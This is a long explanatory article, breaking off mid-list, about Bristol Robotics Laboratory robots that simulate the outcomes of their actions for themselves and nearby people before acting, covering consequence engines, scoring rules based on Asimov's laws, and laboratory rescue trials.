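# Robots that simulate the consequences of their actions for people before acting

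## What it means for a robot to simulate before it acts

Some experimental robots carry a simulation of themselves, their surroundings and the people nearby. Before moving, the robot simulates each action it could take and compares the outcomes for itself and the people. Much of this work comes from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, where the roboticist Alan Winfield and several colleagues built their first such machines in 2014. Their trials used small robots, with a second robot playing the part of the person (a "proxy human").

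*Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) describes the basic scenario, in which a person is walking towards a deep hole and a robot is nearby. The robot can go ahead to the left, go straight ahead, go ahead to the right, or stand still. If it goes left or stands still, it stays safe but the person falls in. If it goes straight ahead, both fall in. It can prevent the person's fall only by going right, into the person's path, which causes a low-speed collision.

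A robot whose only safety rule is "never touch a person" would let someone fall even if it could prevent the fall by colliding with them. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) accept that the collision breaks the robot's normal rules but consider it the more ethical choice, because the fall is the greater harm. The robot's sensors register only the present, so to make this choice it must also estimate what will happen to the person if it does nothing.

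### A simulation in place of an equation

The estimate comes from an internal model, a simulation of the robot and its surroundings in which the robot can try out actions before taking them. The simulation can run on a separate computer. In the first Bristol trials, the simulator ran on a laptop linked to the robot by WiFi, though Winfield argues in Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014) that it is logically inside the robot. A component called the consequence engine runs the simulation for each possible next action and reports what would happen to the robot and to others.

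Control engineers have used the phrase "internal model" for much longer, and they mean something narrower. Their model is typically a set of first-order linear differential equations for the machine under control, which they call the plant. In textbook form:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + d

Here x is the state of the machine (such as its position and speed), u is the set of commands to its motors, d is any outside disturbance, and A and B are fixed arrays of numbers. An engineer can use this model to design a controller that keeps the machine on course in a gust of wind or under an uneven load. But the surroundings enter the equation only through d, so it has no term for a hole two metres ahead or for a woman about to reach it.

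A simulation represents the hole and the woman as separate objects, each with a position and, if it moves, a speed and direction. The robot sets the simulation to match its current sensor readings, runs it forward with one action, then resets it and runs it again with the next. The robot needs no special theory to predict collisions and falls, because they occur in the simulated run.

### Robots that rehearsed before 2014

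Winfield takes the idea of simulating before acting from John Holland, the computer scientist who invented genetic algorithms. Holland wrote in 1992 that an internal model lets a system look ahead to the consequences of an action without committing to that action.

Winfield also takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) traces how Dennett developed his "Tower of Generate and Test" in two books, published in 1995 and 1996. The tower ranks imaginary creatures by how they find out what works. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection, so individuals never learn. Skinnerian creatures learn by trial and error during their lives, which Winfield remarks is fine as long as a bad trial doesn't get them eaten. Popperian creatures test options internally and discard the bad ones before acting. Winfield blogged about the tower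 in *Walterian creatures* (2007) and later called his own robot an artificial Popperian creature.

Perhaps the most striking early robot modelled only its own body. In *Resilient Machines*, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006) built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints and did not tell it how its parts fitted together. The robot made an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then generated 15 candidate models of the body that could explain the readings, and searched for the next movement for which the models' predictions differed most, because that movement would best separate good models from bad. After 16 rounds, the program used the most accurate model to devise a way of walking entirely in simulation, which the robot then performed. When part of one leg came off, the program restarted the cycle from the old model, detected that the leg was shorter, and produced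 a new way of walking.

Earlier robots that recovered from damage by physical trial and error needed hundreds or thousands of attempts. Bongard told Scientific American that this would be too risky for a planetary rover, which might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. The self-modelling robot needed 16 physical movements and about 250,000 simulated ones.

The real robot moved forward, as the model predicted, but not always as far. Bongard and colleagues attributed the differences in gait mostly to friction and to symmetrical postures in which the body could go either way. Roboticists call this mismatch the reality gap, and it affects any robot that acts on a simulation. Lipson's laboratory, now at Columbia University, is still working on self-models. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023) uses vision as the source of the model. Columbia Engineering's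 *Robots Learn How to Move by Watching Themselves* describes robots that learn about their own bodies from raw video, which saves engineers some of the work of writing a good simulator by hand.

Bongard's robot had no model of its surroundings, but the mobile robot in Vaughan and Zuluaga's *Use Your Illusion* (2006) simulated both itself and its environment. It lacked a model of many of its own internal processes, so it could not list all its possible states in advance and search them, but it could simulate a task and see whether it succeeded. The paper recommended this for tasks with a high risk of robot "death", because the robot can learn the same thing from a simulated failure without being destroyed. Winfield regards this work as perhaps the first experimental demonstration of a robot that used a model of itself to foresee and avoid unsafe actions.

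In *Architectures for functional imagination* (2009), Marques and the machine consciousness researcher Owen Holland (not John Holland) named this ability functional imagination. They defined it as the mechanism by which a robot with a body simulates its own actions and their sensory consequences, and behaves better as a result. A robot that runs simulations but ignores them does not qualify. They listed five requirements for functional imagination and tested simple versions on simulated and real robots, including a very complex humanoid modelled on human anatomy. Simulating such a complex robot is slow. Winfield cites another humanoid of this type, ECCE-Robot, whose internal simulation ran at about a quarter of real time even on workstation hardware, so it took about four seconds to simulate one second of action.

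All these machines used simulation for their own walking, reaching or survival. Winfield added a score for what happens to somebody else. A simulator that already tracks moving objects can predict a person's fall as easily as the robot's own, and he called the extension "surprisingly simple". *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) then implemented it in real robots, which sometimes gave up some of their own safety to protect another.

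### Predicting other people

A simulation that includes a person needs a way to predict what that person will do. Philosophers and psychologists call the human version of this ability theory of mind. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) notes that definitions vary a good deal. He uses one he credits to Carruthers and Smith, the ability to explain and predict one's own actions and those of other intelligent agents.

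There are two main accounts of how people work out what others want or will do. According to theory theory, they apply rules about human behaviour, some innate and some learned. For example, a man who sees a stranger with full arms approach a door applies the rule that people with full arms want doors opened. According to simulation theory, he instead imagines himself in the stranger's situation and uses what he would want there to infer what the stranger wants, without needing such a rule.

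The Bristol robots combine simulation and theory. The robot predicts its own actions by running a copy of its controller in a simulated robot. It predicts the person with a single rule, a very simple theory that people keep their present heading and speed unless something blocks the way (the straight-line model). Winfield calls this a hybrid. A robot could also model the other agent exactly as it models itself, as in the imitation work he describes, but this is simplest when the other agent is a robot of the same kind.

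How well the term "theory of mind" fits these robots depends on the definition. A straight-line model predicts movement but hardly explains it. Developmental psychologists usually also require an understanding that other people have beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions, and that their beliefs can be false. Winfield concedes that his robots neither have nor model emotional states. He also says that he and his colleagues realised only afterwards that their experiments were related to theory of mind, and that he chose simulation theory because he could build it, without claiming that it describes people more accurately.

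This literature also contains a second "simulation theory", which is easy to confuse with the one about other minds. In *Conscious thought as simulation of behaviour and perception*, Hesslow (2002) proposed the simulation theory of cognition, which holds that thinking in general uses the same brain processes as acting and perceiving. In his account, the brain starts an action but does not carry it out. Learned associations produce the sensations that the action would have caused, those sensations prompt another unexecuted action, and so on. *An introduction to the main principles of emulation* describes a related mechanism. A predictor takes a copy of each motor command and forecasts the sensory signal that will follow, which helps during movement because real feedback is late and noisy. If the real command is held back, the same predictor can run offline to compare candidate plans.

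Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, based a later version of the design, the ethical layer, on Hesslow's theory. They contrast this layer with earlier proposals for ethical robots, which used symbolic logic to check behaviour against fixed constraints. Their design draws on psychology more loosely than the title suggests. They complain that cognitive scientists mostly take the ability to simulate for granted and don't specify the computation, so they worked out the structure of their simulator from what a robot would need.

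They also mention a proposal that mental simulation underlies human empathy. "Empathy" covers several abilities. Cognitive empathy is working out another's situation, beliefs or feelings, as when an onlooker in the scene at the hole realises that the woman has not seen it. Affective empathy is feeling something that matches what another feels, because they feel it, as when the woman sees the hole and her panic makes the onlooker feel panic too. Concern is being moved to help another for their sake. A person can have one of these without another; a confidence trickster, for example, may have plenty of cognitive empathy and no concern.

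### Whose ethics, and how much of it

In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), Winfield recalls writing two years earlier that a robot could not be ethical, and credits the computer scientist Michael Fisher with persuading him otherwise. His new claim was only that a robot could be "minimally ethical".

These robots use consequentialist ethics, which judges an action by its outcomes. Other theories judge by duties (deontology) or by the character of the person who acts (virtue ethics). The choice is partly practical, because a simulator predicts outcomes and a consequentialist rule needs those predictions as input. Winfield finds it much harder to see how to build a robot that reasons from duty or virtue. Vanderelst and Winfield add that many cultures share a conception of morality in which consequences count.

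In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield reports that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper thought the claim defensible within limits. Almost any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so a robot that predicts consequences takes account of one kind of moral consideration. It may still be unable to pick the right action all things considered.

For the rules themselves the researchers went to science fiction. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics run, in paraphrase:

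1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey people's orders, unless an order conflicts with the first law.
3. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the first or second law.

In *On internal models, part 2* (2014), Winfield says that his group set out to test a consequence engine and ended up with a robot that "remarkably" appears to implement Asimov's first and third laws. The first law forbids letting a person come to harm through inaction, so the robot has to move into the person's path. The law also conflicts with itself here, because the robot rescues the person by colliding with them, and has to accept causing a small injury to prevent a large one.

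Several ethicists and roboticists, including Anderson and Anderson, reject the laws as a guide for real machines because laws can conflict. Vanderelst and Winfield use the laws without defending them or giving them special status. An experiment needs a definite standard, and the laws, unlike utilitarianism and other general theories, are specifically about how robots should behave towards people. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a similar use of the laws, as a "test code of ethics" with obvious shortcomings. A successful trial is therefore evidence that a robot can apply a rule by simulation, but provides little evidence about whether the rule is a good one.

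As for how far such a robot counts as a moral agent, Winfield answers with a scheme from the philosopher James Moor, who in 2006 sorted machines into four kinds:

- Ethical impact agents are machines whose effects one can judge ethically, which takes in practically everything. A kitchen knife can chop food or kill.
- Implicit ethical agents have a design that avoids bad effects, like the blunt plastic knife in an airline meal, or a robot that stops when someone steps in front of it.
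- Explicit ethical agents can reason about ethics.
- Full ethical agents can make moral judgements and justify them. The only known examples are adult humans of sound mind.

Winfield classes his 2015 robot as an explicit agent because it predicts the consequences of its options and applies an ethical rule to choose between them. One could object that comparing numbers under a rule someone else wrote is a very limited kind of reasoning. Winfield partly concedes this, acknowledging that the robot cannot choose its rules or account for its decisions afterwards, and calls it an "ethical zombie". The Bristol group's own use of "explicit" also varies. Two years later, Vanderelst and Winfield described an explicitly ethical robot as one that can both choose and justify its actions, a standard the 2015 robot would not meet.

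## How the robot predicts harm and chooses an action

The Bristol group built two versions of this design. The first, the 2014 consequence engine, controlled e-pucks, which are wheeled robots a few centimetres across. Vanderelst and Winfield later rebuilt it as the ethical layer for NAO robots, which are small humanoids. The two versions score simulated outcomes differently, and the scoring determines when the robot gives up its own safety or disobeys an order.

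### One cycle of the consequence engine

At the start of each cycle, a tracker reports the position and heading of the robot and of anything moving nearby. The engine then simulates each action on its list from that starting point and records what happens to the robot and the person. According to Winfield, the list comes from the robot's ordinary controller.

An "action evaluator" uses these records to give a number to each physical consequence, such as a fall or a collision. A separate "safety/ethical logic" then chooses an action by applying a rule to the numbers, so engineers can replace the rule without changing the simulation. Winfield pointed out on Robohub that a "bad" outcome could mean an unsafe one, one that breaks Asimov's laws, or one forbidden by a standard such as ISO 13482 for personal-care robots. Winfield (2025) describes whichever rule the engineers install as "hard-wired".

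The engine simulates every action on the list before sending anything to the controller, because the rule depends on whether the person fares better under one action than under another, which requires simulating both.

The engine runs in parallel with the robot's main control loop. The loop updates the e-puck's movements ten times a second, including steering away from obstacles that its infrared sensors detect, while the engine produces new results only twice a second. If the loop had to wait for the engine, the robot would be slower to avoid a wall. Because the two are separate, the robot would still drive normally if the engine stopped, but it would no longer predict anyone's fall, and an onlooker might not notice the failure until somebody needed help.

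Winfield compares the engine to a governor, which blocks bad actions and leaves the choice among the rest to the controller. In a rescue, this comes close to commanding a specific action, because if the engine blocks three of four actions, the controller has only one left.

### Four actions and one rule

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with the scene in which a person walks towards a hole. Their danger scale runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and they give a low-speed collision a 4 because it is unsafe but probably low-risk.

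| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot and the person collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls |

The rule has two branches:

- If the person is equally safe under every action, allow the actions that are safe for the robot.
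- Otherwise, allow the action or actions with the lowest danger to the person.

Here the person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Because they are not all equal, the second branch applies, and the robot chooses the action with the person's lowest score, "ahead right", which takes it into the person's path. It would make the same choice if its own score were 9 instead of 4, because its own score doesn't affect the decision. If the person were far from both the hole and the robot, their score would be 0 in every row. The first branch would then apply, and the robot would only have to stay out of the hole itself.

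The rule gives odder results when the person is so close to the hole that no action can prevent the fall. Their score is then 10 in every row. The rule is worded as "equally safe", but it only tests whether the scores are equal, so the robot protects itself. This is defensible, since a second casualty would help nobody, but it depends on which actions are listed. The robot cannot shout a warning unless shouting is on the list. Some later experiments did include spoken warnings. Winfield describes a robot that calls out "danger!" and, if the other answers "ok, understood", reclassifies it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and lets it walk on.

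Now suppose the person's danger is 4 under three of the actions and 3.9 under "ahead", which takes the robot into the hole. The scores differ, so the second branch applies and the robot destroys itself to lower the person's danger by 0.1. The rule puts the person strictly first, as Asimov's laws do, so any gain for the person, however small, outweighs any loss for the robot. A coarse scale of 0, 4 and 10 hides this problem, but it would come up constantly with finer scores, because two simulated runs rarely leave a person in exactly the same state.

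Ties cause another problem. Suppose the person is walking safely past the hole, and only "ahead right" would bump into them. The person's scores are 0, 0, 4 and 0. Because they are unequal, the rule allows every action that scores 0 for the person, including "ahead". The second branch doesn't use the robot's own score, so the robot could drive into the hole even though this wouldn't help the person. Comparing the robot's scores among the tied actions would fix this.

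### Thirty actions every half second

On the real robot, Winfield and colleagues replaced the four hand-picked actions with 30 destinations. They marked out a square metre around the hole and the robot's goal, and laid a grid of 6 by 5 points over it. Each action is "drive to this point", and some of the points lie inside the hole. (The hole exists only in software, as a rectangle 60 cm on each side.)

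Thirty actions need a formula in place of a table, so the team used potential functions. A potential function assigns a number to every point on the floor, much as a map assigns heights, and the robot favours low ground. One function rises with distance from the robot's goal and so draws the robot towards it. A stronger function draws the robot towards a person in danger, but it stays at zero until the simulation predicts that danger. The engine adds the two values at each grid point:

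basic value of a point = pull towards the goal + pull towards a person in danger

The engine then adjusts the result for the danger the simulation predicts. If the straight line to the robot's goal crosses the hole, the goal function alone would send the robot into it. The simulated robot falls, so the engine penalises that action and the real robot goes round the hole.

The pull towards a person also avoids the problem of tiny differences, because this function switches on only when danger is imminent, whereas the published rule switches branch whenever two scores differ at all. But part of the rescue is then written in by hand. The simulation predicts that the person will fall, while the preference for being near someone who is about to fall is already built into the function. Winfield and colleagues say this function is not strictly necessary but greatly improves the robot's reaction time.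 They do not publish the weights, so a reader cannot recompute the robot's choices as one can with the table.

The number 30 comes from the simulation budget, which is how many seconds of simulated future the robot can compute before it must decide again. The simulator, a program called Stage, ran at about 600 times real time. The robot made a new decision every 0.5 seconds, and each simulated run looked 10 seconds ahead:

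600 × 0.5 s = 300 s of simulated future per decision

300 s ÷ 10 s per action = 30 actions

The calculation ignores the time needed to score the results, which was negligible by comparison. The grid covers only part of the 2.2 m by 1.8 m arena because a grid of the same density over the whole floor would need about 120 points, four times as many as the robot could simulate in the time available.

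Improving one of these quantities worsens another. Either looking 20 seconds ahead or deciding every quarter of a second would leave time to simulate only 15 actions. Looking only 5 seconds ahead would allow 60 actions, but the robot would detect each danger later. Simulating more people slows down every run.

In 10 seconds the proxy human travels 0.7 m and the robot at most 1 m. (Winfield and colleagues also give the robot a top speed of 1.0 m/s, but at that speed it would travel 10 m in the same time, more than four times the length of the arena. The distances imply 0.1 m/s.) The simulation therefore predicts a fall only once the proxy human is within about 0.7 m of the hole. The robot can then drive at most 1 m before the fall, so if it has further to go it will arrive too late, even if its prediction is accurate.

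The predictions also contain small errors, because the engine models the proxy human as moving in a straight line and a real e-puck does not drive perfectly straight. Every half second, the engine discards its old forecast and makes a new one from the tracked positions. The proxy human moves only about 3.5 cm in that time, so little error builds up, and the error shrinks as the robot gets closer. The disadvantage is that the robot is not committed to a rescue it began half a second earlier. This hardly matters when one person is in danger, but it can when there are two.

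The straight-line model's exception for obstacles makes a rescue possible. The simulated human swerves when something gets in its way, just as the proxy human does. The engine can therefore predict that the robot will turn the proxy human away from the hole by driving into its path, usually without contact.

The robot predicts harm by checking whether a simulated path ends inside the rectangle that represents the hole. An overhead camera system supplies all the positions. The map, including the hole, is programmed in advance, so the robot could not respond to a new hole.

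### Rebuilding the design as an ethical layer

E-pucks are poor stand-ins for machines that work among people. Winfield reported in *Towards ethical robots* (July 2015) that the group had switched to NAOs. The two robots have almost nothing in common, so Vanderelst rebuilt the whole architecture from scratch. He and Winfield published the result as a preprint in 2016 and as a journal article in 2017. The two versions use different scoring rules.

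*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) adds an ethical layer to the three levels that most robot controllers have. The top level sets a goal, such as "deliver the package to room 221". The middle level breaks the goal into tasks, such as opening a door, and the bottom level turns the tasks into movements of the arm. The ethical layer checks the other levels' output before the robot acts on it. It can check goals as well as movements because its simulator includes a model of the robot's controller and can work out which movements a goal would lead to. This means the robot can detect that room 221 is dangerous before it reaches the door.

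Vanderelst and Winfield prefer to put the robot's ethics in a separate layer for engineering reasons. The layer acts as a fail-safe immediately before each action, and engineers can inspect it without understanding the rest of the robot. They can also give the same robot different rules for a factory and a home. A designer could instead spread the ethics throughout the controller, which is probably closer to how human brains work.

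The layer could also predict outcomes with a stored table or a trained neural network, which would take less computing than a simulation. But a simulation can give a correct answer in situations that the table or training data doesn't cover. Vanderelst and Winfield chose simulation partly because people vary so much that a designer cannot list every hazard in advance.

Their NAO version runs about once a second, in an arena with two small tables, A and B. The experimenters designate one of them as dangerous. A second NAO plays the person, and each cycle goes as follows:

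1. The robot works out where the proxy human is going. It measures the angle between the proxy human's gaze and the direction of each table, and picks the table with the smaller angle.
2. It lists up to five places it could go itself: the two tables, and three evenly spaced points on the straight line between the proxy human and its presumed goal. If the proxy human is standing still, the list contains only the tables.
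3. It simulates each option. Both robots walk in straight lines, and if they come within half a metre of each other, both stop.
4. It scores where each of them ends up and, if one option is sufficiently better, changes the robot's destination.

Inferring a goal from gaze works well here because the experimenters programmed both robots to turn their heads towards their destinations. It may work less well with real people, who might be looking at a phone as they walk towards a hazard.

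In the journal version, the robot also drops any option that it cannot reach before the proxy human does. The experimenters slowed the proxy human to 0.03 m/s and let the robot walk at 0.08 m/s. In the 20 seconds the proxy human needs to walk 60 cm, the robot can cover 1.6 m. At equal speeds, the robot would have far fewer chances to intervene.

The robot considers five options, far fewer than the e-puck's 30. Vanderelst and Winfield justify short lists by citing Donoso, Collins and Koechlin, whose model of human reasoning fitted best when it assumed that people weigh only two or three alternatives at a time. A short list also helps the robot respond quickly.

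### How the layer scores safety

The score depends on how far each robot ends up from the dangerous table. Call this distance d, in metres:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. A high score means safe, the reverse of the e-puck's scale. The number 0.25 sets the curve's midpoint, and 10 sets its steepness.

| Final distance from the dangerous table | Safety score |
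|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.08 |
| 0.25 m | 0.50 |
| 0.36 m | 0.75 |
| 0.50 m | 0.92 |
| 0.80 m | just under 1 |

The layer treats the proxy human as being in danger if its score is 0.75 or lower, which means it would end up within about 36 cm of the table. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the steepness and the midpoint arbitrarily, and say that other values give qualitatively similar results. The score measures distance to a labelled place and does not estimate how badly anyone would be hurt. It can also overstate the danger, because the simulated proxy human walks all the way to the table, while collision detection stops the real one half a metre short, where it would score 0.92.

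The 2016 rule combines the two robots' scores and is meant to reproduce Asimov's laws. If the proxy human has given no order and is not in danger, the layer adds the robot's safety score to the proxy human's. Otherwise, it counts only the proxy human's safety score. If the scores of the best and worst options differ by more than 0.2, the layer sends the robot to the best one. If not, it leaves the robot's current goal unchanged.

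The table below shows four cases. In the rescues, the robot stands in the proxy human's path, 30 cm from the dangerous table, and scores 0.62 for its own safety. The proxy human stops half a metre in front of the robot, 80 cm from the dangerous table, and scores almost 1.

| Situation | Score for the current goal | Best score | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is heading for the dangerous table, with no order and nobody else at risk | 1.08 | 2.00 | Goes to the safe table |
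| The same, but the proxy human has ordered it there | 1.00 | 1.00 | Obeys and goes to the dangerous table |
| The proxy human is walking into danger and has given no order | 0.08 | 1.62 | Intercepts |
| The proxy human is walking into danger and has ordered the robot to the other table | 0.08 | 1.00 | Intercepts, against the order |

An order replaces the robot's current goal and removes the robot's own safety from the calculation, but adds nothing to the score. When the proxy human orders the robot into danger, every option scores the same because the proxy human is equally safe whatever the robot does. The layer therefore does not interfere, and the robot walks into danger. When following the order would leave the proxy human to come to harm, the options' scores differ by 0.92 and the layer overrides the order. Once the proxy human has stopped, the difference disappears and the robot can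 resume the order.

### Scoring obedience directly

The 2017 version handles orders differently. Vanderelst and Winfield built into its model of the person the assumption that people prefer others to follow their orders. They score this preference 1 if the robot obeys, −1 if it disobeys, and 0 if there is no order. The formula combines this score with the robot's own safety if an action leaves the proxy human safe, but uses only the proxy human's safety if the action leaves the proxy human in danger.

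This works for an order to enter danger. Disobeying would raise the robot's own safety score by less than 1 and lower its obedience score by a larger amount. The total score for obeying is higher by more than 0.5.

The formula does not seem to work for a rescue that breaks an order. Vanderelst and Winfield intend the obedience term to drop out when obeying would lead to disaster, but it drops out only for the action that allows the disaster. If the robot obeys and the proxy human reaches the dangerous table, obeying scores 0.08, with nothing added for obedience. If the robot disobeys and saves the proxy human, the outcome counts as safe, so the penalty for disobedience applies in full. Even if the robot itself is in no danger, the rescue scores at most 0.25. That is at most 0.17 more than obeying, and the layer requires a lead of 0.2 before it intervenes.

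Yet Vanderelst and Winfield report that their robot carried out this rescue. Its code may therefore have followed the 2016 rule, or something close to it, rather than the printed formula. The simplest fix would be to ignore obedience for every action whenever obeying would endanger the proxy human.

The 2017 version also changes the margin required for an override. In 2016 the layer compared the best option with the worst, so a single bad option was enough to trigger an override, even when the best two were almost equal. In 2017 it intervenes only if the best option beats the next best by at least 0.2, which is meant to stop noise in the scores from making the robot switch back and forth. Taken literally, this rule could block a rescue when two points on the path would each save the proxy human and score about the same, because neither would lead by 0.2.

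### The awkward cases again

The 2016 rule works better than the e-puck's if-then rule when the robot could make the proxy human only slightly safer by destroying itself, at least while the proxy human is out of danger and has given no order. Suppose the robot could raise the proxy human's safety score from 0.92 to 0.99 by walking up to the dangerous table. Its own score would fall from about 1 to 0.08, and the total from 1.92 to 1.07, so it stays where it is.

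The robot loses this protection when the proxy human's safety is below the 0.75 threshold. If the best it can do is raise that safety from 0.3 to 0.55, it will do so whatever the danger to itself. A few centimetres can determine whether the robot's own safety counts. When the robot has no order to follow, an action that leaves the proxy human 35 cm from the table scores 0.73, while one that leaves it 37 cm away scores 0.77 plus the robot's own safety, which can bring the total to nearly 1.8.

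When no action can save the proxy human, the 2016 rule does worse than the earlier e-puck rule, which protected the robot in that case. Under the 2016 rule, all the options get the same low score and the robot's own safety does not count, so the layer leaves the current goal in place even if it is dangerous. If that goal led the robot into the hazard, the layer would not redirect it, even though damage to the robot would help no one.

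In both versions, a few lines of scoring contain all the ethics, so a small edit can reverse the robot's aim. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) discussed this weakness in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. A bystander would also learn little from the scores about why the robot acted. The 2016 design included a module that would put the robot's reasons into words, for example that it had stopped a woman from entering room 221 because the room was dangerous, but Vanderelst and Winfield did not build it. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, later kept the simulation but replaced the scoring with explicit logical rules, partly because explanations are often hard to extract from a numerical score.

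## Laboratory trials with one and two people in danger

The Bristol group began testing the e-puck version in 2014 and the NAO version in 2015. With one proxy human in danger, the robot rescued it in every run the group reports. With two in danger at once, the robot often saved neither, although it had time to save one.

### One small robot rescues another

Winfield and colleagues ran the e-puck trials on an old robot-football pitch. Each robot wore a yellow "hat" with reflective spheres so a motion-tracking system could follow it. The laptop that ran the simulator also scored the actions and selected one, so the e-puck only drove and avoided nearby obstacles.

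The proxy human was a second e-puck with a much simpler program that made it drive straight ahead and steer around anything close by. It had the same infrared sensors but no information about the virtual hole, so it would drive into the hole unless something made it turn.

In the first trial the robot was alone. The team chose the start and goal so that the direct route crossed the hole, and the robot went round the hole in every run.

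The second trial added a proxy human pointed straight at the hole. In a typical run, the robot set off along its usual route. After about four seconds, its engine predicted that the proxy human would fall, and less than two seconds later the robot had driven into the proxy human's path. The proxy human swerved away from the hole, and the robot returned to its route and reached its goal 14.8 seconds after the start. Winfield and colleagues report success in all of "a number of experiments", but don't say how many they ran.

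They also report no trial in which a robot without the ethical rule met a proxy human, which would have been the natural control. The best comparison is between the first two trials. The robot's route differed only in the middle, where it turned towards the proxy human. This makes it unlikely that the rescues happened only because the robot was already going that way.

The published score of 4 for a collision overstates the risk to the robot. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), Winfield says that the "collision" was simple obstacle avoidance, with no contact. The robot gave up only a direct route and a few seconds.

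### Four tests of Asimov's laws

Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments with the NAO version to test whether the robot prioritizes Asimov's laws in the right order. The arena was slightly larger, 3 m by 2.5 m, with two small tables as destinations. Four cameras tracked reflective beads on the robots' helmets 30 times a second.

| Experiment | Set-up | What the robot did | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
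| Self-preservation | The robot starts towards table B, which is dangerous. The proxy human stands still. | Went to table A instead | The third law applies when the other two are silent |
| Obedience | The same, but the proxy human orders the robot to table B | Went to table B | The second law outranks the third |
| Rescue | The proxy human walks towards table A, which is now the dangerous one. The robot starts towards table B. | Stopped the proxy human, then went to table B | The first law outranks the third |
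| Rescue against an order | The same, but the proxy human has ordered the robot to table B | Stopped the proxy human, then obeyed | The first law outranks the second |

The proxy human gave its orders aloud through a speech synthesiser, and the robot used speech recognition to identify which of two sentences it had spoken. Vanderelst and Winfield used the same code in all four tests, changing only the robots' starting goals and which table was dangerous.

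The evidence that this robot takes orders into account comes from the second experiment, which differs from the first only in the order and ends with the robot at the opposite table. The third and fourth experiments provide less evidence about this, because the robot was already heading for table B in the third and the order in the fourth was to go there. A robot that ignored all orders would have moved in the same way in the fourth experiment.

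That experiment is also a mild test of self-sacrifice, because collision detection stops the robot half a metre short of the dangerous table, where its own safety score is still 0.92 out of 1. The rescue is a stronger test, because the robot went closer to the table than the proxy human did.

Vanderelst and Winfield plot five trials of each experiment. This is enough to show that the behaviour is possible but not that it is reliable. A robot that succeeded only 55% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding five times in a row.

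When the robot blocks its path, an e-puck acting as the proxy human swerves and drives off in a new direction, whereas a NAO in that role, as Winfield put it in 2015, "simply halts". The engine then predicts no danger, and the robot leaves to pursue its own goal, with nothing left between the proxy human and the dangerous table. If the proxy human set off again, the robot would have to detect this on a later cycle and come back, perhaps from the far side of the arena. Neither Winfield's post nor the journal article describes a trial of this.

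In some experiments, Winfield reports, the robot called out "danger!" and did not intervene if the proxy human replied that it had understood. This is closer to how people treat one another, since an adult who knows about a hazard may have a good reason to approach it. It also departs from Asimov's first law, which makes no exception for someone who has accepted the risk. The variant relies on the reply being true, so a woman who says "ok" without looking up from her phone would lose the robot's protection when she needed it.

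### Two people in danger at once

Winfield and colleagues had started writing up the e-puck work when they decided they needed more than "we built it and it works just fine", so they added a second proxy human. Both proxy humans started at the same distance from the hole and pointed towards it, while the robot had the same start and goal as before. The team arranged the positions so that the robot would detect both dangers at about the same time.

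They ran this trial 33 times. The 2014 paper says that the robot rescued at least one proxy human in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Winfield gives the counts on his blog:

| Outcome | Runs out of 33 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both rescued | 3 | 9% |
| One rescued | 16 | 48% |
| Neither rescued | 14 | 42% |

The two accounts are consistent, since 16 and 3 make 19, and 19 out of 33 is 57.6%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 41% to 73%.

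The result looks worse when counted by individuals, since the robot saved only 22 of the 66 proxy humans in danger. Winfield says that the robot clearly had time to rescue one in the runs where it saved neither. A robot that picked one proxy human at the start of each run and drove straight to it should therefore have saved at least 33.

In videos of the failed trials, the robot started towards one proxy human, turned towards the other almost at once, and lost so much time switching that it reached neither. Winfield calls this dithering. In one filmed run, he says, the robot could easily have reached the second proxy human, but both fell.

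The NAO version did the same. Winfield describes five trials in which the robot ran the same code as in the single rescues but started midway between two danger zones and at equal distances from two proxy humans. In three trials, it moved towards one proxy human and then switched to the other. He calls the robot "pathologically indecisive".

He doesn't give the number of rescues in these five trials, but switching doesn't always prevent a rescue. In *Could we make a moral machine?* (2016), he captions a film of the NAO dilemma "our indecisive robot can save them both". Speed may explain the difference. In the single-rescue trials, the ethical NAO could walk more than two and a half times as fast as the proxy human, while the e-puck was about 1.4 times as fast. If the NAOs kept those speeds in the dilemma, the robot could waste several seconds and still arrive in time.

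### How dithering happens

The published e-puck rule covers only one person. The simplest way to extend it to two is to add their danger scores. On the scale from 0 to 10, with 4 for being blocked by the robot, the options look like this:

| Robot's action | Danger to first person | Danger to second person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the first | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Block the second | 10 | 4 | 14 |
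| Carry on to its own goal | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The real e-puck used potential functions with unpublished weights, so its numbers were different, but the symmetry was the same. Either rescue is clearly better than carrying on, and neither is better than the other. The robot then dithers as follows:

1. Both proxy humans come within about 0.7 m of the hole, and the 10-second simulation predicts both falls.
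2. The two rescues score almost the same. A few millimetres of difference in a tracked position can put one ahead, and the robot sets off towards it.
3. Half a second later the robot has covered at most 5 cm. The engine discards its forecast and starts again from the new positions, with no record of its previous choice.
4. The two rescues still score almost the same. If a small error now favours the other one, the robot turns round.
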